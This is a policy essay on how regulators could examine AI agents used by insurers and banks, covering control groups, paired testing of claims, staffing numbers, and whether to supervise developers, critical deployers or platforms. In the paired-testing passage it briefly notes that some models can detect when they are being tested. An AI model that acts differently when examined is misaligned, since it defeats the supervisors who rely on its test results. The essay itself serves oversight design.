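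Identical copies also undermine one traditional use of horizontal examinations, finding the firm that is out of line with its peers. If ten insurers share a faulty model, they will all look normal. Juneja and Sane's debt-collection example suggests a better comparison, in which a bank uses a model to decide which late borrowers get a phone call from a person and which get only automated messages, but keeps a small share of accounts on its previous method. An insurer could similarly give a random 2% of claims to human adjusters. If the agents refused 5% of their claims and the adjusters refused 2% of theirs, examiners would see the gap even if every other insurer's agents also refused 5%.

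An annual cycle of planning, examination and findings works less well for agents because they act so quickly. Hsu's essay for the Systemic Risk Centre says supervisory planning has traditionally been a manual, yearly process that carries over most of the previous cycle's priorities. At 20,000 claims a day, the faulty update in the insurer's stress test would cost the insurer $500,000 in six hours, possibly before anyone had read a report. For harms that spread this fast or are irreversible, Juneja and Sane would have regulators prescribe specific protections, such as automatic cut-offs and limits on what agents can do alone. Examiners would then test whether the cut-off works.

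A record without incidents is also less reassuring when machines act quickly together. A later article from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) argues that in financial markets, such machines can smooth out small fluctuations while making extreme moves more likely and more severe.

Examiners of AI agents have a large advantage over bank examiners because they can repeat a decision and see the result quickly. A loan may take years to go bad, and nobody can make the same loan again to see whether the result was bad luck. An agent leaves logs, and examiners can run a copy of the agent on last year's claims overnight. They can also use paired testing, submitting two applications that are identical except for details that hint at, say, the applicant's race. Juneja and Sane think such checks could expose an unfair credit model within weeks.

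Suppose examiners submit 2,000 pairs of storm claims with the same photographs and repair quotes but surnames from two different groups, and the agents refuse only one claim in 60 of the pairs. If surnames made no difference, each group would have about 30 of those refusals. A split of 45 to 15 would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. No bank examiner could ask loan officers to consider 2,000 imaginary customers without the officers noticing. Some models can also detect tests, so examiners should compare the result with the agents' record on ordinary claims.

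AI supervision has a weaker legal basis than bank supervision. Banks accept examiners in return for a charter and deposit insurance, but AI developers have neither. The framework that President Trump created in June 2026 for reviewing advanced models is voluntary, as Open Banker notes. Compulsory access to a developer's files and staff would therefore need a new law and a different justification, which could be the danger to outsiders. Wills points out that governments also supervise nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. Many important deployers, including banks and insurers, already need a licence, so their supervisors have a right of entry that a new AI agency would lack.

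Supervisors of AI agents would need less secrecy than bank supervisors do. An insurer may lose customers if news spreads that its agents failed a test, but home insurance customers have no deposits to withdraw, so they can't start a run. Supervisors could therefore publish more of their findings, which would help outsiders notice if they were lenient or unfair. They should still withhold details that would help an attacker, and people may still speak more freely in private. Banks that deploy agents remain vulnerable to runs. Juneja and Sane warn that agents managing customers' cash could all respond to the same signal and start a run at machine speed.

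### Examiners for 1,000 deployers

In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banking groups, or 120 to 160 people altogether. At the same intensity, 1,000 deployers would need

1,000 × 15 to 20 = 15,000 to 20,000 examiners.

AI could reduce that number. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that about three-quarters of the 35 responding authorities were using AI in their supervision, up from 24.2% a year earlier. The most common use was summarising. Hsu expects AI to let supervisors cover more, faster and better, but argues in *The New AI Jobs in Supervision* that agencies will also need new kinds of staff to build the tools, fit them to their agency's work and make sure people can trust them.

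If only 120 to 160 people had to cover 1,000 deployers as closely, each examiner would have to do the work of 125. Better summaries won't make that possible, because although software might read every log, people would still have to interview managers, judge excuses and decide when to switch an agent off. So a supervisor has to choose which deployers to leave mostly alone.

### Developers, critical deployers or platforms

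Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI rather than particular models or uses. They compare banks with drug makers. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve it as a product. But a safe bank product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail. They think AI developers are more like banks, because a developer's security, staff vetting and internal use of its models all affect how much danger its models pose.

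Their illustrative rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They prefer this to a threshold based on training computation, such as the 10²⁶ calculations in SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's small model o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet it outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, partly because it spent longer on each answer. Thomas's proposed membership rule uses the same number, so the same objection applies. A spending threshold would also exempt small companies, but a developer that found a much cheaper method could stay below it.

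Regulating every use of AI would be far more burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, that might have required an impact assessment from an employer advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. They worry that such rules would slow the spread of useful technology. But they accept that impact assessments could be reasonable when an insurer or a bank uses AI to decide health claims or loan applications, so their argument is compatible with supervising some deployers.

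A supervisor could examine only the critical deployers, such as firms whose agents can make large payments without approval or run services that people can't do without for a day. Full bank-style teams for 50 such firms would require 750 to 1,000 people. This approach would miss firms that matter only as a group. In India, a ransomware attack on one technology provider cut about 300 cooperative and rural banks off the payments network, as Juneja and Sane recount, though none of those banks would have seemed critical on its own.

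An examiner at the shared provider would have had a better chance of seeing the danger. For AI agents, the equivalent is the platform, meaning the cloud service or software on which many companies run their agents. A platform may hold the agents' permissions and logs, and it can enforce a payment limit for all its customers. The supervisor could station permanent teams at the main platforms and visit a random sample of deployers. If a visit takes five people four weeks, 100 visits a year would take 2,000 person-weeks, or the work of about 43 full-time examiners.

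The table compares the three choices, using the insurer's changes as a test. The numbers of critical deployers and platforms are only illustrative.

| Whom to examine | Staff needed | Faulty update in March | Bank-details tool in May | $50,000 credentials in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten developers | 150–200 | Might catch it before it reaches insurers | Would miss it | Would miss them |
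| 50 critical deployers | 750–1,000 | Could see the wrong payments, if the insurer is on the list | Could catch it, if the insurer is on the list | Could catch them, if the insurer is on the list |
| Ten platforms and 100 random deployers a year | 195–245 | Could see who uses the new version, but perhaps not the mistakes | Could catch it if the tool runs through the platform | Could catch them if the platform manages credentials |

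Random visits alone would be a weak deterrent. With 1,000 deployers, each would have a one-in-ten chance of a visit in any year. Even if a visit always exposed a missing control, a company that cared only about money would leave the control out unless the penalty was more than ten times the saving. The supervisor would also need a list of deployers to draw from. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registration and identification for autonomous agents, which could supply such a list.

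None of the three choices reliably covers all the insurer's changes, so a combination makes more sense. If the ten developers run five of the platforms themselves, teams of 20 at those developers and the other five platform companies would need 300 people. Teams of five at 50 critical deployers would need another 250, and the random visits about 40 more, for a total of about 590. That is roughly four times the number the Federal Reserve had at its eight largest banking groups, but a small fraction of 15,000.

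A new agency need not employ every examiner. Insurance and bank supervisors should examine the deployers they already license, because they have legal access and know what a properly settled claim or a sound loan looks like. The AI agency could concentrate on developers and platforms and send the other supervisors its test cases. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation for low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch*). But a low-risk use can become a high-risk one when someone adds a tool, so even lightly supervised firms should have to report changes in what their agents can do.

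### Private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private organisations do much of this work. The government would authorise and oversee several such organisations, and developers could choose whether to join one. The organisation would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models.

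Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several methods should compete because nobody yet knows which ones work. A private body could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. Hadfield discusses a related idea, regulatory markets, in which private regulators compete under government oversight.

Competition among certifiers could produce better tests, but the histories of Washington Mutual's supervisor and Gujarat's auditors suggest that it could also reward leniency. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Having the government assign each developer to a certifier at random is a safeguard with some evidence behind it, but it would remove much of the competition Ball wants.

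The legal protection also has a drawback, because the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to prevent misuse. It would do little for deployers such as the insurer, whose main legal risk comes from its own agents' mistakes, not from customers who misuse a model. Private certifiers are therefore best suited to technical testing. They could hire specialists at market rates, and a public supervisor would decide what to do about the results.

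### Four objections

Cost is a serious objection to supervising every deployer but a weak objection to supervising large developers. At Thomas's figure of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, a team of 20 would cost $20 million, or 2% of the spending that would bring a company under Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule. The burden on a deployer is mostly paperwork, and Juneja and Sane warn that heavy documentation requirements would push banks towards models that are easy to document or make them delay using AI. Asking for logs and test results that the firm needs anyway would cost less. The supervisor should exempt agents that are too cheap and harmless to justify even that.

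Opponents also fear that supervision would hold back innovation. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the libertarian writer Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Closely supervised banks in the American study grew as fast as others, but a study of established lenders can't count useful products that nobody launched. Wills replies more convincingly that a government that can see inside the companies can wait before restricting them, whereas one that knows little may impose crude rules after the first disaster. This argument holds only if supervisors are willing to leave harmless projects alone, and Wills admits that they might use their powers too eagerly.

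The risk of arbitrary decisions is harder to reduce, since even bank supervisors lack the clear standard of safety that Tarullo looked for. For deployers, published error rates would help, and a firm could challenge the examiners' count. No agreed measure exists for developers, so supervisors need the most discretion there, and it is also hardest to control. Written reasons, a quick appeal to officials outside the examining team and expiry dates on emergency restrictions would help, but two honest examiners could still reach different conclusions about the same model.

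Mission creep is the danger that a supervisor created to prevent serious harm will end up handling every complaint about AI. Politicians might ask it to protect jobs or favour domestic companies, and Juneja and Sane want supervisors to resist economic nationalism especially. Wills would define the supervisor's scope clearly and leave other problems to the regulators that already handle them. In the insurer's case, the AI agency could look for faults in the shared model while the insurance supervisor dealt with unfair refusals. But one bad update can cause both problems, so the law should require the two agencies to share evidence while keeping their responsibilities separate.
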